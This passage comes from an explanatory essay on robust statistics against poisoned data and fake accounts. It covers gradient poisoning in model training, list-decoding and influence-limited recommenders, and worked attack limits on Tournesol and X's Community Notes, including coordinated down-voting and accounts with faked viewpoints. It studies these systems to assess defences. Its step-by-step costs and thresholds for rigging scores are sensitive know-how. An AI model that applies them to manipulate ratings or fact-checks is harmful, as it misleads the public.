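Hoang also tested whether using fewer features makes training safer. The main experiments used 5,000 honest data points and two other defences, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The attackers knew the true model and sent gradients that pushed directly away from it.

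As the number of features grew, the error first fell, because the model could represent more of the truth, and then rose, because the attackers had more directions to exploit. The largest models did worse than a model that had learned nothing. The more false points there were, the smaller the best model was. Two false points among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression with a trimmed mean. For that ratio, the theorem's formula gives a threshold of over a billion parameters, so staying below the threshold does not make a model safe.

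Tests on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 60,000 images of clothes showed a similar pattern. Large models performed very badly even when no more than 1% of the gradients were false.

These experiments favour small models in two ways. In the tests with 5,000 points, Hoang arranged the features in order of importance and removed the least important first. A real platform would have to use data that may be partly false to work out which features matter. The largest linear models also had only one honest data point per parameter, which made them unusually vulnerable to false data.

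Another option is to group the data by user and let each user contribute a single gradient. An attacker gains nothing by adding more data to the same account, and each honest gradient becomes more informative because it combines many points. Hoang conjectures that if every honest user supplies *m* data points, the dangerous model size becomes roughly *m* times larger. The benefit would be smaller if users disagree.

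### A better estimator for large models

The strongest reply to Hoang's theorem is a different estimator, given in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023). It applies to linear regression with bell-curve features that have no preferred direction, a case that Hoang's theorem covers. The method selects data points by their labels. The average of the selected points' features lies in the direction of the true model, so a robust estimate of that average reveals the model.

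If a small share ε of the data is false and honest labels have noise of size σ, the error is at most a constant times σε, however many features there are. The method needs about *D*/ε² data points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 1.7 million parameters and 1% false data, that is about 17 billion points, fewer than Hoang's theorem assumes. So the theorem shows a weakness of the geometric median and the clipped mean that not every estimator shares. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) shows that an error proportional to σε is unavoidable even with unlimited data, so no method can do much better in this setting.

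The estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes that the attacker adds false data without changing the honest data. It also requires the platform to know how the features vary. Without that knowledge, fast methods become much weaker. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty by κ, the highest variance of the features in any direction divided by the lowest. The paper's algorithm works only if εκ is small, and its error is then at most a constant times σ√(εκ).

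Suppose 1% of the data is false. Ignoring constants, the earlier estimator's error is about 0.01σ when the features are known, and the new algorithm's limit is 0.32σ when they are unknown and κ = 10. At κ = 100, εκ is 1 and there may be no guarantee. A platform with a few very popular items and many obscure ones could easily have a κ that high.

Methods that use more data, on the order of *D*² points, can avoid the dependence on κ, but for a million features *D*² is a trillion. Adil and colleagues show that efficient algorithms of one broad type need roughly *D*² points to beat the σ√(εκ) error, and that when εκ is large, algorithms of another type can need far more than *D* points even to do much better than a model that always predicts zero. These results rule out many known techniques, but someone could still find a fast algorithm of a different kind.

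### When the attackers are most of the sample

The limits so far apply when most of the data is honest. But attackers who are rare on the platform can still be the majority on an item with few ratings, as in the experiments on Yelp data.

Abuse reports make this worse, because only people who object to something send them. Suppose 100,000 people watch a harmless video, one of them reports it by mistake, and 50 coordinated accounts report it too. The attackers make up 0.05% of the audience but 98% of those who reported it. The platform could count each silent viewer as a vote for the video, but most people also stay silent about videos that do break the rules.

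Choosing whom to ask would work better. If 1% of accounts were malicious and a platform asked 11 random users about the video, the chance of a malicious majority would be about one in two billion, assuming everybody replied. If attackers always replied but only 2% of honest users did, a third of the replies would be false, and attackers would have a majority in about one in eight groups of 11 replies.

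Another option is to cap each voter's effect, as Lipschitz resilience does. A cap works without an honest majority, but it may prevent the majority's view from prevailing. Mehestan, a capped method by Allouah and colleagues, can recover an opinion that all voters share, but they conjecture that no capped method can always recover one that only a majority of active voters share. If they are right, a platform has to choose between protecting items that have few votes and guaranteeing that the majority's view prevails.

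### Real users who have been misled

In robust statistics, data counts as false if it comes from an attacker. When a propaganda campaign persuades real people, their ratings are genuine, so an accurate estimate of honest opinion has to include those ratings.

Suppose 100 people give one star to a video that makes a false health claim. Adding 40 fake five-star ratings leaves the median at 1. If a campaign instead persuades 51 of the 100 people to give five stars, the median rises to 5, and no robust estimator would detect anything wrong.

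El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe how fake accounts can help bring this about. The accounts like and share real users' posts that fit the campaign's message, which encourages those users to write more such posts. If the platform later removed every fake like, the genuine posts would remain.

Campaigns can also distract people without persuading them of anything false. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the term "mute news" for important subjects that get too little attention, and cite research finding that most Chinese disinformation seemed intended to draw attention away from controversial topics. If people watch and like something else, all the signals they send are genuine. The paper gives examples of such campaigns but does not estimate how many people they have misled.

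One possible remedy is to give more weight to well-informed people, but somebody has to decide who they are, and experts can be wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the American Psychiatric Association's manual once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. A system that treated the manual as the truth would have marked people who disagreed as unreliable.

Whether this is a failure of robust statistics is also debatable. If a vote is meant to find out what people think, the median measured that correctly when it rose to 5. The problem arises when a platform uses the result as evidence that the health claim is true.

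### A short list and a few trusted answers

No method can always identify the right answer when at least half of the data is false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a method can often still produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the truth.

False data either resembles honest data, in which case it can't move the answer far, or looks different enough to form a separate cluster. If 10% of the data is honest, there can be at most ten separate clusters of that size. The platform can then use a small amount of verified data to choose among the candidate answers. Choosing from *m* answers takes a number of verified points proportional to log *m*, so a longer list requires few extra points.

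If a fraction α of the data is honest, the error of the best answer on the list is roughly σ/√α, where σ is an upper limit on how much honest data varies in any one direction. With α = 10%, that is about 3σ. If a film's honest ratings typically vary by one star, the error would be about three stars, which would make the answer useless. But in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, honest points typically lay 100σ from their centre, so an error of 3σ would be small. The method is therefore better suited to learning many numbers at once than to protecting a single score.

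A list of possible answers could also help minorities, because a group with distinctive tastes can form its own cluster. A recommender might keep several answers and use different ones for different people, but it would still need verified data to tell a real minority from a group of coordinated accounts.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies a similar idea to ratings. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection but has time to check only a few. Some raters are reliable, and the rest may collude to deceive the manager. The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a large cluster. The manager checks a random sample of items and gives more weight to raters whose choices match the results.

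The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are a minority. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable ones' pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, so that praise for a good product becomes praise for a bad one. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and only an outside check could show which group was reliable.

Because each person rates only a few items, two raters may have rated none of the same ones. The algorithm therefore looks for clusters in the whole table of ratings. It also assigns every rater the same number of top items. Otherwise, a spammer who praised half the items could have more influence than an honest person who praised only the best tenth.

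The manager and each rater do not have to do more work as the collection grows, provided that the number of raters grows as fast. But the amount of work can be large. Suppose half of the raters are reliable, and the manager wants a selection whose average quality is within 0.1 of that of the best tenth of items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constant factors, the paper's formulas give about 5,300 ratings for the manager and 800,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the number for the manager is close to the minimum in some cases.

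The platform also has to assign items at random, but on most sites people choose what to rate, which lets attackers concentrate on one product. If honest users have very different tastes, the reliable raters may not agree with the manager closely enough for the theorem to apply.

### Making users earn influence

A recommender can also start with little trust in each account and increase it as the account proves useful. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a system that does this separately for each person who receives recommendations.

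Suppose Ben rates a film, and his rating changes the system's prediction for Ana. If Ana later rates the film, the system can check whether Ben's rating made the prediction more accurate. Ben gains influence over her future recommendations if it did, and loses some if it made the prediction worse.

The system limits each rater's influence so that the harm they can do on the next film never exceeds the good they have already done plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker who creates *n* fake accounts can therefore do at most *c* of net damage in total, even if most raters are dishonest. Raters also have a reason to be honest, since accurate ratings earn them the most influence.

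But the limit applies to the total over all films. An attacker can spend months giving accurate ratings and then use the accumulated influence to promote one bad film. The attacker has done as much good as harm by this measure, but may still profit. The system also counts only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker might do further damage by misleading later predictions. And it measures accuracy against Ana's own ratings, so if a campaign has misled her, raters who share her mistake will gain influence.

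The system also ignores part of what new honest raters contribute until they have earned enough influence. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* = 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles this limit.

They also prove that no other system with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. This is because an informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the informed rater's.

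As the number of possible fake accounts grows without limit, so does the amount of information from honest raters that a recommender must discard to resist them. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard all of that information, so even a reputation system needs some way to limit how many accounts one person can create.

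## Tournesol, a recommender built on robust statistics

Tournesol, a non-profit website that recommends YouTube videos, tries to limit both how many accounts have influence and how much each one has. Its co-founder Lê Nguyên Hoang, who also wrote *The poison of dimensionality*, makes science videos on YouTube and was worried about troll campaigns there. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, he and some friends spent a year building the site in their spare time, and set up an association to support it in April 2021. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Tournesol* that they began by collecting new data because no algorithm can protect a system if most of its data sources are malicious. They wanted judgements from people whose identity they could check.

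Volunteers pick two videos and move a slider to show which one the site should recommend more widely, and by how much. They answer as if they were the algorithm, so their choice may differ from what they enjoy watching. They can also compare videos on nine other qualities, such as reliability and clarity. Comparing two videos takes more effort than clicking "like", which probably puts some volunteers off. The founders chose comparisons over ratings because people use rating scales differently and might overuse the extremes.

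Software called Solidago turns the comparisons into scores. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) gives an early version of its formulas and settings. Readers can use them to work out what would happen to a particular video, such as a new lecture on earthquake safety.

### Deciding whom to trust

A user whose email address belongs to a vetted domain starts with a trust score of 0.8, and everyone else starts with zero. Tournesol's managers keep the list by hand and accept a domain if it seems unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts there. The list has included EPFL (a Swiss university), the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders, but not Gmail.

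Most people have no such address, so users can also vouch for one another. A vouch states that an account belongs to a human who uses no other active account on the site. It does not mean that the person is a good judge of videos. Trust then spreads by this formula:

trust = min(1, starting trust + 0.8 × Σ (voucher's trust ÷ (voucher's number of vouches + 5)))

Suppose Ana has a vetted address and vouches only for Ben, who uses Gmail. Ben's trust is 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.11. If Ana vouches for a second person, Ben's trust falls to 0.09. Without the 5 in the formula, the second vouch would halve Ben's trust, so users might hesitate to vouch for anyone new. Ben would need eight vouches worth 0.11 each to match a vetted account.

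A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other have no trust, as under TrustRank. But Ana might be dishonest and vouch for them. Hoang and colleagues prove that removing one user's vouches changes the total trust on the site by at most β/(1 − β) times the trust that user has without those vouches, where β is the 0.8 in front of the sum. This multiple is four, because Ana can pass on at most 0.8 of her trust, the accounts she vouches for can pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. She can therefore add at most 3.2 units of trust, as much as four more vetted accounts would have, however many fake accounts she vouches for.

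The theorem does not limit the number of vetted accounts. The founders cited hacking as one reason for refusing personal email domains, but hackers can also break into a university's email system. Each address they created there would start with a trust of 0.8.

### Dividing the votes

Tournesol gives untrusted users a small say so that newcomers can take part. For each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who has rated it. If the total is *T*, the software can grant up to 2 + 0.1*T* extra units of voting rights. It does this by setting a minimum voting right, never above 1, and raising everyone below the minimum to that level. Private ratings count half as much as public ones because outsiders cannot check them.

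If the trusted raters of the earthquake lecture have a total trust of 10, the allowance is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. When 1,000 new accounts also rate it, each gets a voting right of 0.003. Together they hold 3 of the 13 units of voting right, or 23%.

| Total trust of a video's raters | Most that untrusted accounts can hold | Their share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2.4 (three vetted accounts) | 2.24 | 48% |
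| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

Three vetted raters who agree can therefore outvote any number of untrusted accounts. If a video has no trusted raters, untrusted accounts control the whole vote, and only the rule for combining scores limits their effect on the video's score.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The software next estimates how much each user likes each video they have compared. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the rating systems for chess players. In this model, each video has a hidden score for each user, and the user tends to favour the video with the higher score, more strongly when the gap is large. The software finds the scores that best fit the user's answers, with a slight pull towards zero.

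Suppose Ben makes one comparison and moves the slider all the way towards the earthquake lecture. The published formula gives the lecture a score of 5 and the other video −5. If he moves it only halfway, the scores are about 0.86 and −0.86. Extreme answers can therefore produce very large scores, and Tournesol's data contains many scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

The software also estimates how uncertain each score is. For Ben's extreme answer, the uncertainty is 10, twice the score. Roughly, a score affects the final result only if it differs from that result by more than its uncertainty, so a single extreme comparison has little effect. Ben can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the lecture with more videos. He can still lie at this stage, but he would distort only his own scores.

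### Finding a common scale

Users' scores are not directly comparable. Someone who compares only excellent videos will still give half of them a below-average score. Hoang joked that reviewers from Paris always complain and reviewers from Marseille always exaggerate. A video that happened to attract the complainers would get an unfairly low score.

Allouah and colleagues prove that adjusting each person's scores separately, for example by stretching them to run from 0 to 1, cannot reliably solve this problem when people rate different items. Their method, Mehestan, uses the items that two people have both rated. The table adapts an example from their paper.

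| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Ben's scores | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben's scores, halved | – | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's scores, halved and lowered by 2 | – | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The gap between videos 2 and 3 is twice as large for Ben as for Ana, so Mehestan can halve Ben's scores to make the gaps equal. His scores are then 2 points higher than hers on both videos, so it subtracts 2 from each of his. All four videos now have scores on one scale, although neither person rated all of them.

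On a site with many users, each person who has rated some of the same videos as Ben in effect votes on how much to stretch his scores. A fake account could choose its ratings so that it votes to stretch them by a factor of a million. Mehestan therefore combines the votes using Allouah and colleagues' resilient version of the mean, and uses the same method to calculate how far to shift his scores. One voter can directly change each of these results by at most *L*/7, or about 0.014 when *L* = 0.1. This limit is smaller than *L* because a change in Ben's scale also affects other calculations. The proof shows that all the effects together change a video's final score by at most *L*.

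The malicious voters in Allouah and colleagues' simulation were crude, but each scored all 300 items, while an honest voter scored about 24. If 17 malicious voters joined the 150 honest ones, making up 10% of the total, an average item would have 12 honest scores and 17 malicious ones. The limit on each voter's influence still helped. However, when nobody attacked and votes were very sparse, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that rescaled each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the median for each item. This was because too few pairs of voters had rated the same items.

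Tournesol's votes are also sparse, so the site uses a modified version of the method. It takes the users with a trust of at least 0.1 and selects up to 100 who have compared the most videos. It puts these users' scores on a common scale, then fits everyone else's scores to theirs. This also saves computing time, since doubling the number of both users and videos could make the original method take 16 times as long.

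The modification weakens the guarantee because it gives the selected users a lot of influence over the scale. Hoang and colleagues write that they put accuracy ahead of security at this step because the site had few active users. The trust requirement is also low. Ana's vouch alone gives Ben a trust score of 0.11, so he would qualify if he compared enough videos.

### The number on the screen

Before combining the scores, the software divides them by a measure of their spread, so that about 90% lie within one unit of the middle. Volunteers mostly compare good videos, so a video with a middling score on Tournesol is probably much better than a random one on YouTube. The software therefore also shifts the scores until only about 15% are below zero, the default for a video that nobody has rated.

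It then combines the scores for each video using the regularised median, with *L* = 0.1 for a full voting right of 1. The result *x* becomes a displayed score of 100*x*/√(1 + *x*²), which is always between −100 and 100.

Jakylla (2023), a user of the site, reported that since August 2023 a video has needed a score of 20 before Tournesol will recommend it, which takes at least three contributors. The need for three follows from the formulas. One full vote can raise an unrated video to 0.1, displayed as 10, two can raise it to 0.2, displayed as 19.6, and three can raise it to 0.3, displayed as 29.

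The same formulas give the highest score that attackers could achieve for a video that nobody else has rated:

| Attackers | Total voting rights | Highest displayed score |
|---|---|---|
| One untrusted account | 1 | 10 |
| Any number of untrusted accounts | 2 | 19.6 |
| One vetted account and any number of untrusted ones | 2.88 | 28 |
| One vetted account and many fakes that it vouches for | 6.4 | 54 |

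Outsiders alone would not quite reach the threshold, but one dishonest person with a vetted address could exceed it. Jakylla describes videos with scores above 50 as top recommendations, so vouching for many fake accounts could put a worthless video in the best category. Honest users could lower the score again, but only after finding the video and comparing it with others.

Attackers have less power over a video that trusted users have already rated. Suppose raters with a total trust of 10 all give the earthquake lecture an internal score of 0.9, which Tournesol displays as 67. If 1,000 untrusted accounts then give it the lowest score they can, the displayed score falls to 57. If each of those accounts had a full vote, they could push it almost to −100.

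The outcome is worse if the trusted raters disagree. If half of them strongly favour the lecture and half strongly oppose it, its score is about zero. The 1,000 accounts can then raise the score to 29, which makes the lecture eligible for recommendation. Hoang and colleagues have designed a resilient measure of how polarising a video is, which could help identify such cases, but Tournesol was not using it in 2023.

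### A site with few users

By August 2023, over 7,000 contributors had made more than 137,000 comparisons of some 27,000 videos, or about 20 comparisons per contributor. They were adding about 2,000 comparisons a week. All the software ran on a modest server with four processor cores.

The recommendations appear on the website and, through a browser extension, on YouTube's home page. Over 7,000 people were receiving them in 2023. Tournesol updated the Firefox version of the extension in May 2026 and was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part. By then 45 people had rated that version. ExtScope's *Tournesol Extension*, a page on an extension-tracking site, lists 38 reviews of the Chrome version. Many users never rate an extension, so these totals do not show whether the audience has grown or shrunk since 2023.

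With so few volunteers, many videos take a long time to get a useful score. One active user wrote on *Tournesol (English)*, a forum run by users, that they were the only person to have compared about half of the 200 or so videos they had rated. A video that only one person has compared cannot score above 10, however good it is. A news report might be out of date before three people have compared it.

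Low participation also makes the attack limits more worrying. In posts from about 2024, *Tournesol (English)* reported only 15 to 19 newly compared English-language videos in a week. One video, judged by seven contributors, ranked fourth out of 103 for the month with a score of 25. One vetted account, helped by two untrusted ones, could have put an unrated video above it.

The volunteers chose to join, so they are not a cross-section of the public. Those with the most trust mainly work or study at organisations whose email domains Tournesol accepts. Vouching brings in other people, but only those who know somebody who already has trust. Even a perfectly robust estimate of this group's opinion could differ greatly from what most YouTube viewers would recommend. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that email checks exclude most potential contributors and cannot guarantee that there are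 no fake accounts. The managers' control over the list of domains is another weakness, and the 2022 paper left it to future work to find a secure way for the community to decide.

Tournesol is unusually easy to check because its code is open and anyone can download the comparisons that users have made public. An outsider could look for groups of accounts that always favour the same videos, which is rarely possible on a commercial platform.

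No serious attack on Tournesol seems to have become public, but this is weak evidence that the defences work, because a high rank on such a small site is worth little to a seller or a government. If YouTube used the same method, attackers would have much more reason to steal vetted email accounts or pay for vouches. They could also pay real people for their votes. The Amazon customers who wrote five-star reviews in return for refunds could each have received an honest vouch, because they were real people and may have had only one account.

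## Community Notes under simulated and real attack

Community Notes is X's fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears under the post if enough contributors from different points of view find it helpful. The code and ratings are public, as with Tournesol, but attackers have far more to gain because notes can appear under a prime minister's posts during an election. Meta has adopted the same algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar programmes.

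X chooses notes with a bridging algorithm, a ranking rule that rewards agreement among people who usually disagree.

### How a note gets published

To take part, volunteers need at least six months of activity on X, a confirmed phone number and no history of breaking the rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software, a form of matrix factorisation, then models each rating as

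r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u measures how generous rater *u* is compared with other raters.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a number that the software works out from their past ratings. It usually reflects politics, but which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.
- f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. The product f_u·f_n is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways.
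- i_n is the support that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's score, and X normally displays the note if it exceeds 0.40.

The software fits numbers to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n (0.15 compared with 0.03), according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). The software therefore attributes support to shared viewpoints wherever it can, and raises a note's score only for support that viewpoints can't explain.

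Once the raters' own numbers are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is f_n, and the height at the centre, where a neutral rater would be, is i_n. The table shows the scores of invented notes with 70 ratings each, about the average on X. The raters have viewpoints of 0.5 or −0.5, and μ and i_u are both 0.17, a typical value.

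| Raters | Share who find the note helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each side, all in favour | 100% | 0.57 |
| Half on each side, 85% of both in favour | 85% | 0.44 |
| All on one side, all in favour | 100% | 0.28 |
| 63 on one side in favour, 7 on the other against | 90% | 0.19 |
| 35 on one side in favour, 35 on the other against | 50% | 0.14 |

Only the top two notes pass. The third has unanimous support, but all of it comes from one side, so the software attributes most of that support to the raters' viewpoint. Even an unlimited number of supporters with that viewpoint would raise the note's score only to 0.29. When raters are evenly divided between the sides, a note needs approval from about 80% of them to pass.

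### A simulation with honest and dishonest raters

X's records can't show which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated notes and raters. The study gave 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters "true" values for each term in the formula, generated 1.8 million ratings in a pattern like X's real data, and ran X's code on them. A note counted as helpful if its true values met X's own standard, so the test measured how well the algorithm identifies notes that meet that standard, not whether notes are accurate.

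Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in the main tests. The paper's discussion gives a range of 30–40% for the most favourable conditions. When raters differed greatly in how generous they were, more than 80% went unpublished. Sparse ratings probably explain much of this. In the large simulation, the average rater saw fewer than 1% of the notes. In a smaller test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

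Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who did not coordinate with one another. They voted normally on unhelpful notes but against notes they thought were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the system published only unhelpful notes.

If the bad raters opposed only notes with a particular slant, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to block every helpful note on that side, and notes on the other side were unaffected. Blocking 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

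X tries to filter out bad raters by discarding the ratings of anyone whose votes match the algorithm's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This works as long as the verdicts are right. Suppose 90% of honest raters on both sides approve of a note. If 5% of all raters are bad, the note scores 0.45 and passes, so votes against it count as mistakes and the filter can remove people who keep making them. If 12% are bad, the note scores 0.39 and fails. Votes against it then don't count as mistakes, so the bad raters stay and can help block the next note.

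The 90% in this example is invented, but in the simulation the filter also stopped working at about 12%. The simulation used a single dataset for each combination of settings, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Judging raters by how often they agree with the outcome may also change how honest people vote. In September 2022 X began to tie the right to write notes to this measure. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. It concludes that people were voting strategically to match the majority. The programme was also expanding quickly at the time, which could account for some of the change, although established raters shifted more than newcomers did. If people were voting strategically, the rule weakens the independent disagreement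 that bridging depends on.

### Accounts that only seem to disagree

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used X's real ratings up to January 2025 to study a smaller attack. The algorithm estimates a rater's viewpoint only from their past votes. A group can therefore vote on ordinary notes so that some of its accounts appear to be on one side and some on the other. When they all support the same note later, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opponents. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes were assigned viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

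In the earlier table, the note with 70 supporters on one side scored 0.28. Helpful votes from just four such accounts, at −0.4, would raise it to 0.42, enough to pass, because nobody else on their side has voted.

Selvam and colleagues calculated how many extra votes each recent note on X would need to reach the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten, which depends on how widely the attackers can spread their viewpoints.

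| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all those below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main finding is that attackers could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores. This assumes the wider range, which real users cover but the simulated accounts did not reach. With the range the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The attack works mainly on middling notes and could not lift any that raters had clearly rejected. A low score does not prove a note is false, since an accurate note about a divisive subject can score badly.

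Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50, which covers ten prepaid phone plans at $3 a month and the labour of casting ten votes at five cents each. Passing an ordinary phone check costs far less, but Community Notes accepts only numbers from carriers it trusts. The estimate covers one month, although accounts must be six months old before they can rate. If an attacker had to pay for all ten plans throughout, they would cost $180, but using the same accounts on other notes would lower the cost per note.

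The paper also shows that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score. In the earlier example of a note with 70 supporters at 0.5, the software fits a line that slopes upwards, which predicts that people further to that side would like the note even more. A "not helpful" vote from someone at 1 contradicts that prediction, so the software flattens the line. The flatter line attributes less of the supporters' approval to their viewpoint, and its height at the centre, which is the note's score, rises from 0.28 to 0.33. A "helpful" vote from the same person would have raised the score only to 0.29. This effect occurs only when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and the new rater is more extreme in the same direction.

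Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X, and Selvam is a former intern on the team. The researchers therefore knew the system in detail, but they also had an interest in showing that X had dealt with the problem. They did not run the attack on the live system. Their calculation leaves out X's other safeguards and assumes that nobody else votes after the attackers. On X, a note that is displayed attracts more ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again.

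### X's safeguards

X's software looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and it can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if a note then scores too low, X waits for more ratings. Both checks make it riskier to use the same accounts many times, but they are less likely to catch a group that attacks one note and stops.

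X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This would stop an attacker from getting a note published by adding only "not helpful" votes. Three such votes from raters at 1 would lift the note with 70 one-sided supporters to 0.41, but the note would still have no helpful ratings from the other side. The rule does much less against accounts with faked viewpoints, because the attackers already have accounts on both sides.

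Another filter holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. It can hold back a note even when most of the note's raters support it.

After the research for *Gaming Consensus*, X added a defence against people who seek out a particular note to vote on. X asks some contributors to rate notes through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It now calculates a separate score from only the ratings it asked for. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

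If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker who wanted ten votes in that sample would need about 1,000 accounts instead of ten, which would raise the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. Like the random panels discussed earlier, this check works only if enough honest people reply. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can block a note that doesn't deserve to appear, but it does not restore one that attackers have voted down.

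X could make attacks harder by waiting for more ratings before showing a note, but later notes reduce reposts less. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research that found reposts fell by about 50% when a note appeared within 12 hours, and by less than 10% when it took about 48 hours.

### Votes against notes in the 2024 UK election

Attackers can also use votes to remove a note. Selvam and colleagues found that a few votes could push the scores of many displayed notes back below 0.40, the threshold for display. X makes this slightly harder by letting some notes stay up until their scores fall below 0.39.

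The news site Indicator uncovered what appears to be a political campaign to manipulate Community Notes, possibly the first on record. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They also wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

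An unusually high proportion of the notes that the five accounts opposed lost their helpful status. This does not prove that the accounts caused the losses, because other people were also voting and the group may have chosen controversial notes that were already likely to lose that status. It is unclear who ran the accounts, so the case is not evidence that the Conservative Party was involved. Indicator adds that the group's objections were sometimes correct.

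The ratings are public, so someone could test the effect of the five accounts by rerunning X's algorithm without them. If a note stayed above the threshold only when their votes were removed, those votes would have been decisive, but this would not prove that the note deserved to stay.

Some people openly campaign against notes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) describes an influencer with over 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and asked their followers to vote down the note on the post. The note received a surge of unhelpful ratings within an hour and later disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of the posts concerned no longer have visible notes.

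The Columbia Journalism Review reports a similar case on Telegram, where a channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The timing in these cases makes the appeals a plausible cause, but a post with a large audience also attracts people who would oppose the note without being asked. Any followers who do respond are real people, not fake accounts. De la Fuente and colleagues also looked for foreign influence operations in the data and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation.

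### How often published notes disappear

Notes often lose their helpful status. Chuai and colleagues examined 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes about politics and health were more likely than others to disappear, as were notes on posts by accounts with many followers. This high rate of loss is another reason to be careful about blaming five accounts for the losses in the UK.

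Once X displayed a note, people with views similar to its author's became more supportive, while those with opposing views became more hostile. Opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around publication. Rerunning X's algorithm without the ratings that opponents added after a note appeared raised scores most for the notes that had disappeared.

This is good evidence that votes from opponents helped to remove notes, but it doesn't show whether those opponents coordinated or disagreed independently. Chuai and colleagues argue that polarised voting explains the removals better than poor note quality does, partly because the new ratings were positive overall. However, a bridging algorithm is designed to reject notes with mostly positive ratings if the support is one-sided. Some notes may have appeared before enough opponents had seen them, in which case the algorithm worked as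 intended when it removed them.

The study came out in 2026, but its data ends in July 2024, before X added the check based on ratings it requests. The R Street Institute has newer data on notes written from September 2025 to March 2026. X was displaying 8.9% of those written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI accounts. These figures don't show how many notes had appeared and then disappeared. Just 24 AI accounts had written 13.9% of the notes on display, so a bias shared by their operators could affect many of the corrections that users see.

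### One note or the whole system

The whole simulated system collapsed when 12% of raters were bad. Attacks on individual notes can be much smaller. *Gaming Consensus* found that fewer than ten votes could be enough, and the UK group had only five accounts.

X's data contains about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. But an average note in the simulation had 92 ratings, and about 11 of them would come from bad raters if they made up 12% of the total. This is close to the ten votes in *Gaming Consensus*. An attacker would have to supply that many bad votes on many notes to disable the whole system, but on only one note to attack a single target.

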